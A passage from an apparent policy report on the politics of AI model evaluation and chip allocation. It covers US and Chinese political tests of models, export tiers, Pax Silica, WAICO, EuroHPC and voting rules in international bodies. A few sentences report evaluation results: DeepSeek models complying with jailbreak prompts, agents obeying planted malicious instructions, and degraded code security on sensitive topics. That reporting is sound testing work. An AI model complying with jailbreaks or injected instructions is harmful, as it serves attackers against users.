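Adan and colleagues worked only from documents, which don't show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise in languages. "None recorded" means only that a report doesn't mention a role, and lead institutes may have described their own work more fully than that of others. The evidence on the American role in the language and cybersecurity exercise is weak, and the researchers' own rating reflects this. Three of them coded the African projects independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they didn't publish how often they had disagreed.

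The study does not show political capture. Singapore and the UK led most often, and both have far less compute than the United States. Roles didn't follow alliances, since Canada, a close American ally, had much the same role as Kenya. Nobody has produced evidence that a lead institute chose a task or a scorer to help its allies.

The arrangement would still make such a choice hard to detect, because one institute can write the annotation guide, run the models, pick the scorer and lead the analysis. Somebody else would have to rerun the test to check whether the result would change if the developers came from different countries, and the published reports describe no clear right for the contributing institutes to do so.

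### Scoring Chinese models on Chinese politics

A government can also openly make a test political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the passage in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

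CAISI published its first large evaluation under this instruction in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Much of it was ordinary security testing. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions an attacker had planted.

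The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 matched the party's talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. Lutnick presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates".

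CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions, so the model's scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in Just Security that CAISI has found that this agreement increases with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin.

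The basic finding is probably right. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, says developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the Chinese Communist Party's guidance of public opinion. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, says Chinese law requires DeepSeek to align its answers with party propaganda. Beijing's published rules do impose political requirements on AI services.

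The choice of what to test is political. The plan's instruction applies to Chinese models because they are Chinese, and CAISI's questions check for agreement with one foreign party. An American model that repeated Washington's preferred account of an American war would not be marked down, because the test has no question about that. As in the Universal Periodic Review, a rival's criticism can be both accurate and selective. This isn't capture, because CAISI is a national agency openly following its government's instructions. It would become a problem if an international body adopted the same questions and presented them as a safety test.

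Selection has also worked in the other direction. According to Just Security, UK AISI had published assessments only of American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a dedicated assessment. American models were more capable, which is a fair reason to test them first, but the published record was still uneven.

The US government also controls when results appear. The former official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months while its leaders hesitated. In August 2026 Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. He also cited reports that the White House had blocked some of CAISI's assessments and forced out two of its heads. One of them, Collin Burns,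 formerly of the AI company Anthropic, held the job for four days.

Khanna belongs to the opposition and relies on press reports, but CAISI's later work fits part of his account. NIST lists cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics as the domains of its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4. Officials may have dropped the political questions to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, or because other risks seemed more urgent. Either way, other countries could not rely on such an institute for a steady record of results.

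### Ideological requirements at home

China tests its own models for political content, and it does so before the public can use them. Rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 turned this into numbers:

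1. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.
2. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample.
3. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample.

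The last requirement means that a model cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether. It has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way.

Some tests that look purely academic also contain political questions. Chinese developers often report their scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two broad tests of knowledge in Chinese. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) links both tests to university researchers, not regulators, and says they reflect a consensus on the correct way for a model to discuss China's political system. C-Eval's subjects include Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought alongside physics and medicine. If a joint body adopted such a test to measure Chinese-language ability, it would also adopt the political questions.

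The United States also has an ideological requirement. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as the main example of an ideology that distorts answers. In the same month, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. NIST also wrote the document that the network's guidance builds on, so other members have reason to check what a revised American text leaves out.

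China's rules reach much further than the American order. They cover services offered to the public, and the state can keep a model off the market. The American order covers only what the federal government buys, so a developer whose model fails can still sell it to everyone else. The order's standard of neutrality is also easier to defend than loyalty to a party's values, but an administration that names only its opponents' ideology as a source of bias is not applying that standard neutrally.

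Chinese and American tests can also score the same answer in opposite ways. A model that gives the Chinese Communist Party's account of a disputed event may satisfy a Chinese examiner but lose marks at CAISI. An international evaluator could not combine the two tests into one score without choosing between the two countries' standards.

### Which tests could rivals share?

Rivals could share a test most easily if they agreed on what counts as a good result and lost little by revealing their testing methods.

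| Test category | Would both governments want the same result? | What they could probably share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and coding | They would agree on the correct answers | Questions, methods and scores |
| Resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks | Mostly | Methods and failure rates, but not new attacks |
| Fraud and impersonation | Mostly | Tasks, translations and scoring guides |
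| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | For criminals and terrorists, but not for their own armed forces | Definitions and reporting formats |
| History, territory and party politics | No | Very little |
| Social values and bias | Only in part | Methods for measuring differences between groups |

The case for shared testing is strongest where anyone can check the answers. CAISI, an American agency, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 per cent on one mathematics test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 91.8 per cent, even though it concluded overall that Chinese models lagged behind. It published this result because whether a proof or sum is correct does not depend on who marks it. Governments could still argue over which tests to include, but they would have less room to dispute the results.

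Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share. The United States and China both want to stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, but a good test reveals what its designers know about the subject, and a good cyber test may contain attacks that work. The Canadian institute has proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets and details of jailbreaks, according to UK AISI. Allies can share the withheld material in confidence, but the United States and China probably could not. Each would have to trust results it could not fully check or repeat the test with its own materials.

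Some technical tests require politically sensitive prompts. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. Beijing would agree that insecure code is bad, but it might still refuse to take part in a test whose prompts mention Tibet or Falun Gong. If the joint body dropped the test to keep China as a member, it would miss a real flaw.

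Leaving politics out is therefore not neutral. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that denies it is wrong, whatever any government wants. A body with both powers as members would probably have to leave such questions to national institutes and independent researchers. It might measure only whether a model answers the same question differently in different languages, since members would not have to agree on which answer is true. Such a test would detect the gap between Kimi K2's Chinese and English answers, although China could still object to the list of topics.

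The network's members have agreed on some principles for evaluating models, but they list which dangers to test for first as an open question. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and estimates of uncertainty. China could accept almost all of them. One point asks evaluators to consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work less well in some settings, and Beijing could cite it to defend its own content rules.

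Access would cause a further dispute even over the easiest tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so American and British testers can examine them without permission. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret, so Chinese testers could study those models only from outside, on terms that the companies or the US government set. An agreement to test one another's models equally would therefore require larger concessions from the United States, which needs such an agreement less urgently.

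## Who decides which countries get AI compute today?

The United States has more influence over who gets advanced chips than any international body does. American companies design most of them, and American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. One group of countries, Pax Silica, has formed around the United States, and another, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has formed around China. Neither has a formal procedure for allocating compute, though EuroHPC, a European partnership that buys supercomputers and shares out the time on them, has had one for years.

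| Arrangement | Who decides | Stated criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences | The Commerce Department, with the State, Defense and Energy departments | National security and foreign policy | A company can appeal within the Commerce Department; a country cannot |
| Pax Silica | Member governments, led by the United States | Commitment to trusted supply chains | No formal procedure |
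| WAICO | A council of member states | None for compute, which it does not allocate | Nothing to appeal against |
| EuroHPC | The EU and participating states admit countries; scientists rank projects | Ties to EU programmes for countries; scientific quality for projects | EU courts |

### The three tiers and what replaced them

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for chip sales to almost every country. It sorted countries into three tiers.

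| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | Very few limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states | A national quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes | In effect, no sales |

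Second-tier countries had generous exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the quota. A local company that met American security standards could get its own, much larger allowance, and a first-tier cloud company could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one second-tier country. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. With such an agreement, the imaginary applicant for 60,000 chips could have got them without changing its data centre.

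The Commerce Department said it chose first-tier partners because they had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking to others, and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Customs records can support the first reason, but judging whether a company's use of AI serves those interests is political by definition.

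But alliances don't explain the whole list. Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states belong to NATO and were in the second tier, while neutral Ireland was in the first. The list split the EU's single market by putting 17 of the 27 members under a quota. If Poland thought its controls were as good as Ireland's, it had nowhere to take the complaint.

The rule was meant to keep the most powerful AI systems in trusted countries while still letting others buy a useful number of chips. Nvidia opposed it, and Microsoft objected that the quotas would lead second-tier countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration agreed with much of this criticism. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

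That left the older rules of 2022 and 2023, under which exporters need no licence to sell to most American allies. They do need one for China and other embargoed countries, where officials refuse by default, and for a few dozen more, including Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the Gulf states, where officials approve by default. Approval is not guaranteed, however, and large sales to the Gulf came to depend on negotiations between governments.

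During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of power. In return, the Emirates promised to fund American data centres at least as large. In November the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each company's allowance was larger than the basic three-year quota for its whole country under the old rule.

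In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which it had previously blocked. Sellers have to submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have bought. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. The administration argues that sales keep the world's developers dependent on American technology. Critics in both parties say the chips will strengthen China's armed forces and its AI companies.

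A chip sale made in exchange for a promise to invest is closer to a commercial bargain than to a decision based on alliance or ideology, the political criterion defined earlier. Other decisions look more political. In July 2026, the headline "U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict" appeared alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If the US relaxed the curbs because of that support, the Emirates gained chips for the same kind of favour that seems to have earned some Security Council members loans. The order of events doesn't prove this, because the Emirates had been negotiating for more chips, and promising to invest, for over a year.

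Separate deals also make favouritism harder to detect. The three tiers were crude, but anyone could read the list and ask why Poland was not in the top one. When each government negotiates its own terms, outsiders cannot easily tell what a comparable country would have received. A company that is refused a licence can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, which refused it. American law leaves the courts very little room to review the decision, and the foreign government whose data centre needs the chips is not a party to the case.

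### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and by August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In June, a wider group of 35 governments signed a looser AI Opportunity Statement. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reported that the statement covers cooperation on research, energy, minerals and computing infrastructure.

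Membership does not entitle a country to chips. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes the framework as non-binding and says that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The United States also wants members to adopt export controls and rely less on US adversaries. Many members hope for more. India joined in February 2026, and the Indian Council of World Affairs, a think tank, wrote that membership could bring the country computing resources, investment and more bargaining power, according to Financial Express. The Commerce Department would still have to license any restricted chips.

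The sponsor's case is fairly strong on minerals. China has near-monopolies in several critical minerals and has used them to retaliate in the tariff war Trump began. A country that depends on a rival for inputs has good reason to look for other suppliers, and a group of buyers can finance mines and refineries that no single buyer would pay for.

The membership rules are more controversial. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The draft was undated, and ChinaTechNews.com reported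 on 19 August that Washington had not yet sent it.

China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances", according to Outlook India. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market, according to a ChinaTechNews.com report citing the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A neutral government could make much the same complaint, since it might sign WAICO's treaty to get training for its civil servants without changing its chip security.

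Excluding a country on this ground would be purely political, because the only fact that matters is which other group it has joined. Pax Silica is openly a coalition of partners, so this would not be capture. The danger is that the condition might influence decisions outside Pax Silica. The department that drafted the letter also has a say in export licensing, so an expelled country could reasonably fear being denied its next licence, even if no rule connected the two.

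### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

WAICO is a treaty organisation, which makes it more formal than Pax Silica. According to Financial Express, WAICO concentrates on cooperation and governance while Pax Silica concentrates on technology and supply chains, so the two are not direct equivalents. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through WAICO's founding agreement article by article.

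The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions include aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, helping them build expertise, and supporting open-source AI. Magliveras lists no power to allocate compute. The closest function is a platform to match supply and demand among members, which could one day advertise spare computing time, though sellers would still decide whom to serve.

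WAICO has two organs, a Council of all the members and a secretariat. The Council elects its chair taking geographical balance into account. It makes decisions by consensus if it can. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. The table shows how this voting rule works if everyone present votes yes or no.

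| Members | Needed for a quorum | Yes votes needed at a bare quorum | Yes votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras calculates that a decision could pass with as few as 13 votes if the organisation had 29 members, and with a single vote if it had three. The first figure should be 14, because 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of the 20 members who must be present. The second is possible only if one of the two members present abstains and the Council, like many international bodies, does not count abstentions. His broader concern is still sound. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so two governments could at first take decisions in the name of a world organisation.

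On paper, China cannot dominate such a body the way the United States can dominate one with weighted votes. In a full meeting of 38 members, China would need 12 others to block a decision and 25 others to pass one, so the voting rules are more equal than those of the IMF or of MacAskill's proposed AGI project. China would have to exert influence through the informal channels described earlier, and it has several. It proposed the organisation, wrote the invitations, hosts the headquarters and is by far the strongest AI power among the members.

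Money is one of these channels. Members will pay annual contributions scaled to their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, possibly adjusted for their level of development. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. Under that rule, a donor could not pay to change WAICO's mission, but a Chinese cloud company could probably still pay for courses that teach officials to use its own products, because spreading AI skills is one of the purposes.

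Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for admission. The Council approves applications, so in principle it could reject a country for any reason, but so far China has been recruiting members. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam came to sign on 31 July. By mid-August the number of signatories had risen from 29 to 38. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a self-published account of a Foreign Ministry briefing, reports that it was still 38 in November, when China's legislature ratified the agreement. Two more ratifications would bring the agreement into force.

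KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The complaint is reasonable, because most of the countries that signed WAICO's agreement do not belong to the network that tests models together, had no say in the American tiers and own very little compute. Kenya is an exception in that it belongs to the testing network.

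American critics expect the organisation to spread Chinese standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing's approach to AI safety puts the security of the regime first. They cite, for example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical questions. Countries that adopted such standards would find Chinese models easier to approve and American ones harder. They conclude that Washington should join and shape multilateral talks on AI, because Beijing would face less opposition in them if it stayed away.

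Their evidence comes from China's domestic rules, and they wrote two months before governments signed the WAICO agreement, so it shows what China might propose, not what WAICO has done. They are also defending American commercial interests. Even so, aligning technical standards is one of WAICO's stated functions, and its members could adopt a safety standard with a political section by consensus if they cared more about Chinese investment than about the wording.

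China can also share AI without WAICO. Developers downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, according to ChinaTechNews.com, which quotes figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone can run a downloaded model without a council's permission, although the larger ones still need many chips. However, CNA reports that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. If it did, WAICO's members would depend on Beijing's decisions much as others depend on Washington's.

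### How EuroHPC shares out machine time

The EU and a group of European governments set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 because few of them could afford a world-class supercomputer alone. It has helped pay for machines in Finland, Italy, Spain, Germany and elsewhere. Since 2024 it has also been setting up "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to computers suited to training AI models.

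The European Commission holds half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, on behalf of the EU. The participating states share the other half, and for decisions about a particular supercomputer, each state's share depends on what it has contributed to that machine. The Commission can therefore block any decision but cannot pass one alone. Small members have less to fear from this arrangement than they would if one national government held half the votes, because the Commission answers to the Union as a whole.

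Funding partly determines who gets machine time. The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest systems and receives a matching share of the time, which it offers to researchers across the participating countries. The host and its partners keep the rest. For example, if a machine provides 100 million hours a year and the EU has paid 50 per cent of the cost, the EU receives 50 million hours. The three states that paid the other 30, 15 and 5 per cent keep the remaining 50 million between them.

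| Contributor | Share of the cost | Hours a year | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 50% | 50 million | Researchers in any eligible country, by competition |
| Host state | 30% | 30 million | Users the host chooses |
| Second state | 15% | 15 million | Users that state chooses |
| Third state | 5% | 5 million | Users that state chooses |

A country that paid nothing towards this machine can still win some of the EU's 50 million hours. Finland's LUMI is shared in roughly the same way, with half of its capacity going to EuroHPC and half to a consortium of countries that helped fund it.

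The competition for the EU's share has several stages.

1. EuroHPC announces how much time is available on each machine.
2. Its staff check that the applicant works in an eligible country and that the project is for civilian purposes.
3. The computing centre checks that the software can run efficiently on its machine.
4. For large requests, outside scientists score the project on its excellence, its likely impact and the quality of its plan, and a panel ranks the proposals.
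5. The best proposals receive time, usually for a year, until the available hours run out.

Small requests for testing or developing software skip the scientific scoring. An applicant who believes EuroHPC broke its own rules can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The judges would look for legal and procedural faults or an obvious error, and would be very unlikely to rescore the proposal. This is still a better remedy than the other three arrangements offer, because the court is independent of the body that made the decision.

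### Politics at the door

Politics affects EuroHPC mainly when the EU decides which countries may take part. A country has to be an EU member or have an association agreement with one of two EU funding programmes, Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. For countries outside Europe and its neighbourhood, Horizon Europe's rules explicitly include political criteria (an open market economy, respect for human rights and democratic institutions) as well as scientific capacity.

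Admission can become a bargaining tool even with a close and scientifically strong neighbour such as Switzerland, which had taken part in EuroHPC from the early years. In May 2021 the Swiss government ended talks with the EU on a general treaty governing their relations, and the EU then declined to associate Switzerland with Horizon Europe. As a result, Switzerland lost its place in EuroHPC for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. Relations later improved, and in November 2025 the two sides signed an agreement that brought Switzerland back into the programmes. Swiss researchers could use LUMI throughout, because their country had helped to pay for that machine and kept its national share.

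The EU's defence was that access to its research programmes is a benefit of a wider relationship, and it did not want a partner to choose only the parts it liked. A membership organisation can legitimately take that position, but the exclusion was still political.

The ranking of projects is less open to political influence. A minister who wanted to help a national laboratory would have to influence several foreign scientists to gain a modest amount of computing time, and the state already controls its own share of any machine it has funded. These guaranteed shares probably protect the open competition, because governments can meet their national priorities outside it, but they give richer countries more time. Large countries will also tend to win more of the open competition simply because they have more research groups, so a count of awards by country would not reveal favouritism.

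EuroHPC is well designed, but it has worked under easier conditions than a global allocator would face. Its members are mostly allies, they share a legal system, and for most of its history they have divided computing time for climate models and protein studies. The EU now plans AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which companies could use to train large commercial models. A government might fight much harder over who gets to use one.

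EuroHPC's supply of chips is also subject to American export rules. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Under the diffusion rule, Germany could have bought these freely, while a similar machine in Greece or Poland would have needed part of a quota or an exception. Even if European scientists had ranked every proposal for computing time fairly, the number and location of the computers would have depended partly on a list drawn up by the US government.

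### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, the first country in Central Asia to do so. Three weeks later its minister for artificial intelligence, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the conference there and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, KBC reported. By August Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, which CNA said had set off "alarm bells" in Washington.

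Each membership made sense on its own. The Kazakh government said Pax Silica could bring investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing. WAICO offered good relations with China, a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners, and joining requires little of members. Staying out would also have been conspicuous. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) reports that five other members of a post-Soviet communications association to which Kazakhstan belongs also signed, including Russia and Uzbekistan.

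If the State Department sends its letter and is prepared to act on it, Kazakhstan will have to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. Leaving WAICO would offend Beijing and give up a vote equal to China's, but Kazakhstan would lose no compute, because the organisation has none to give. Losing Pax Silica would put at risk the investment Kazakhstan joined for. It would also damage relations with the US government, which licenses the chips Kazakhstan's data centres need and gives it no vote on those licences. Kazakhstan's national supercomputer, which opened in 2025, uses Nvidia processors.

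In the passages of the draft letter that Reuters published, the United States bases its concern on conflicting "expectations", which Kazakhstan could resolve only by leaving the other group. The United States could also have a technical reason for concern, because Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, and Western governments have worried since 2022 that restricted goods reach Russia through Central Asia. But Kazakhstan could address a complaint about smuggling by improving customs checks, without leaving the group.

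Kazakhstan can resist in some ways. It has minerals that the United States wants, so expelling it would hurt Pax Silica's purpose. A state that signs WAICO's treaty does not become a party until it ratifies, so a government that had not yet ratified could also put off doing so and tell each side what it wanted to hear. After ratification, leaving requires at least a year's notice. A small country with no minerals and no large neighbour seeking its support would have less to bargain with. If Washington told it to choose, it would probably have to follow whichever power supplied its chips.

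## Does a more diverse membership protect a body or paralyse it?

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has both the United States and China as members. A body that included both, along with many countries allied to neither, would be harder for one bloc to steer, but it might never agree on anything. The diversity that matters here is how much members' interests differ, and a long or geographically wide membership list does not guarantee it. The ten institutes that test AI models together come from five continents, but none is from a rival of the United States.

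The argument for diversity is mainly that it gives the staff more room to apply the stated criteria. Members who want different answers can't easily agree on an instruction to the staff, or on a punishment for ignoring it. The staff will find it hard to resist if every powerful member wants the same answer.

The argument against a more diverse membership is that members who disagree may decide nothing, or may cut a text until nobody objects. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because some governments feared the effect on climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the scientists' full report, which far fewer people read.

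### How the voting rule changes the result

Suppose an AI body has 30 members: ten in country A's camp, ten in the camp of its rival B, and ten in neither. The staff report that a model from A has failed a safety test. A's camp always votes against such a finding and B's always votes for it. The unaligned members support it only if the evidence is good.

| Rule | If the finding is accurate | If the finding is wrong |
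|---|---|---|
| All 30 must accept it | A's camp blocks it | A's camp blocks it |
| 20 of the 30 must accept it | It passes, 20 to 10 | It fails, 10 to 20 |
| 16 of the 30 must accept it | It passes, 20 to 10 | It fails, 10 to 20 |
| It stands unless all 30 reject it | It stands | It stands, because B's camp won't reject it |

A diverse membership helps under the two majority rules, because neither camp can win without members who care about the evidence. Under unanimity, the same membership can't act on an accurate finding. The last rule leaves the staff most free to follow their own judgment, even when it is wrong.

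If ten more allies of A replaced the unaligned members, A's camp would have 20 votes. Under either majority rule, it could defeat an accurate finding about A's model and pass a false one about B's. Unanimity would then be B's only protection, so a country that expects to be outnumbered has good reason to demand a veto. The example also assumes that nobody can buy the unaligned members, but the studies of Security Council members and their loans suggest that a great power would try.

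The World Trade Organization has used both extreme rules. A panel's ruling on a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But appointments to the organisation's appeals body need consensus, so any member can block them. The United States has done so, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. Protecting rulings from a veto is of limited use if one member can block the appointment of judges.

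### Disagreement among the IMF's largest shareholders

Some statistical evidence on the effects of disagreement comes from the IMF. In *Master or Servant?*, a conference paper he published in revised form in 2010, Copelovitch (2008) studied 197 short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. He treated the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France), which together held about 39 per cent of the votes, as a joint employer of the Fund's staff. In practice the board approved loans by consensus, giving more weight to members with more votes, and almost never changed the staff's proposals.

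Copelovitch thought that disagreement could affect a loan in three ways. The less interested shareholders might demand a smaller loan or more conditions in return for their consent. The five might take turns supporting one another's favoured borrowers. Or the staff might use the disagreement to follow their own judgement, whether to apply sound economics or to expand their own role.

To measure disagreement, he looked at how much the banks of each of the five countries had lent to the borrower, and at how similarly each country and the borrower voted in the UN General Assembly. The total bank lending and the average voting similarity measured how strongly the five cared as a group. The spread between them measured how much their interests differed, using the coefficient of variation:

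coefficient of variation = 100 × standard deviation ÷ mean

The table applies the formula to three imaginary borrowers, each of which owes $10 billion to banks in the five countries.

| Lending by each country's banks | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| $2 billion each | 0 |
| $6 billion from one country, $1 billion from each of the others | 112 |
| $10 billion from one country, nothing from the others | 224 |

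The middle borrower is fairly typical, since the average in Copelovitch's data was 116. His results for loan size depended on whether the five countries had a strong interest in the borrower.

| Interest of the five countries as a group | Effect of more uneven bank lending | Effect of more uneven voting ties |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
| Weak | No significant effect | No significant effect |

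When the five countries' banks had a lot of money at stake, borrowers received larger loans if the exposure was evenly spread than if it was concentrated. That fits the idea that governments with little at stake demanded something from the others in return for their consent. Mexico was an exception in 1995. It received 688 per cent of its quota even though European governments had doubts about the rescue, which the United States strongly favoured.

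Voting ties had the opposite effect, which Copelovitch attributes to shareholders supporting each other's allies in exchange for support for their own. The board took no formal votes that would confirm this, but he found signs of it in minutes on Mexico and South Korea. If he is right, a more diverse board may grant more political favours instead of cancelling them out. Members of an AI allocator could support computing time for each other's allies in the same way.

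The study only indirectly supports the idea that disagreement frees the staff. Copelovitch infers that the staff had more freedom when the five countries cared little about a borrower, because the split between those countries then made no measurable difference to the loan. This suggests the staff gained their freedom from the countries' indifference rather than their disagreement. The members of an AI evaluator would probably care a lot about a leading company's newest model.

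His measures are also imperfect. A government whose banks have lent nothing to a country may have no objection to a loan, so governments can have uneven stakes without being in conflict. Copelovitch and Powers (2021) later criticised the use of UN votes in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, because the votes show a country's general outlook but not how strongly it feels. In their data, the correlation between the size of a loan and the borrower's distance from the United States in UN voting was only −0.07. This weakens the horse-trading result, which relies on the same kind of vote.

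Copelovitch and Powers instead measured ties by the treaties and international organisations that countries had joined. With this measure, the evidence of American influence was mixed and depended on whether the United States shared its interests with the other large shareholders. An average of the five countries' ties often predicted loans as well as American ties did alone. These results give some support to the argument for diversity, because they suggest that the United States needed partners. They also conflict with part of Stone's account. He treats American options outside the Fund as a source of power within it, whereas Copelovitch and Powers think those options limit American power there, because other members want the United States to use its own resources first.

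None of this evidence comes from a board divided between adversaries, because the five shareholders were four Western countries and Japan, an American ally. Copelovitch also doubts that giving developing countries more votes would make the IMF less political. He thinks this would replace the interests of five governments with those of others, and that the extra disagreement would give the staff more power. More powerful staff are not necessarily neutral, as the managers who altered *Doing Business* showed.

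### Consensus after 2022: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a better test because some of its members became open adversaries. Its 42 member countries, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Each country then controls exports of the listed goods under its own law.

Through CoCom, the predecessor of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the United States and its Cold War allies restricted exports to communist countries. CoCom's members had a common adversary, and each could veto another's sale of a listed item. Wassenaar began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. It dropped the veto over individual sales but required consensus to change the lists of controlled items.

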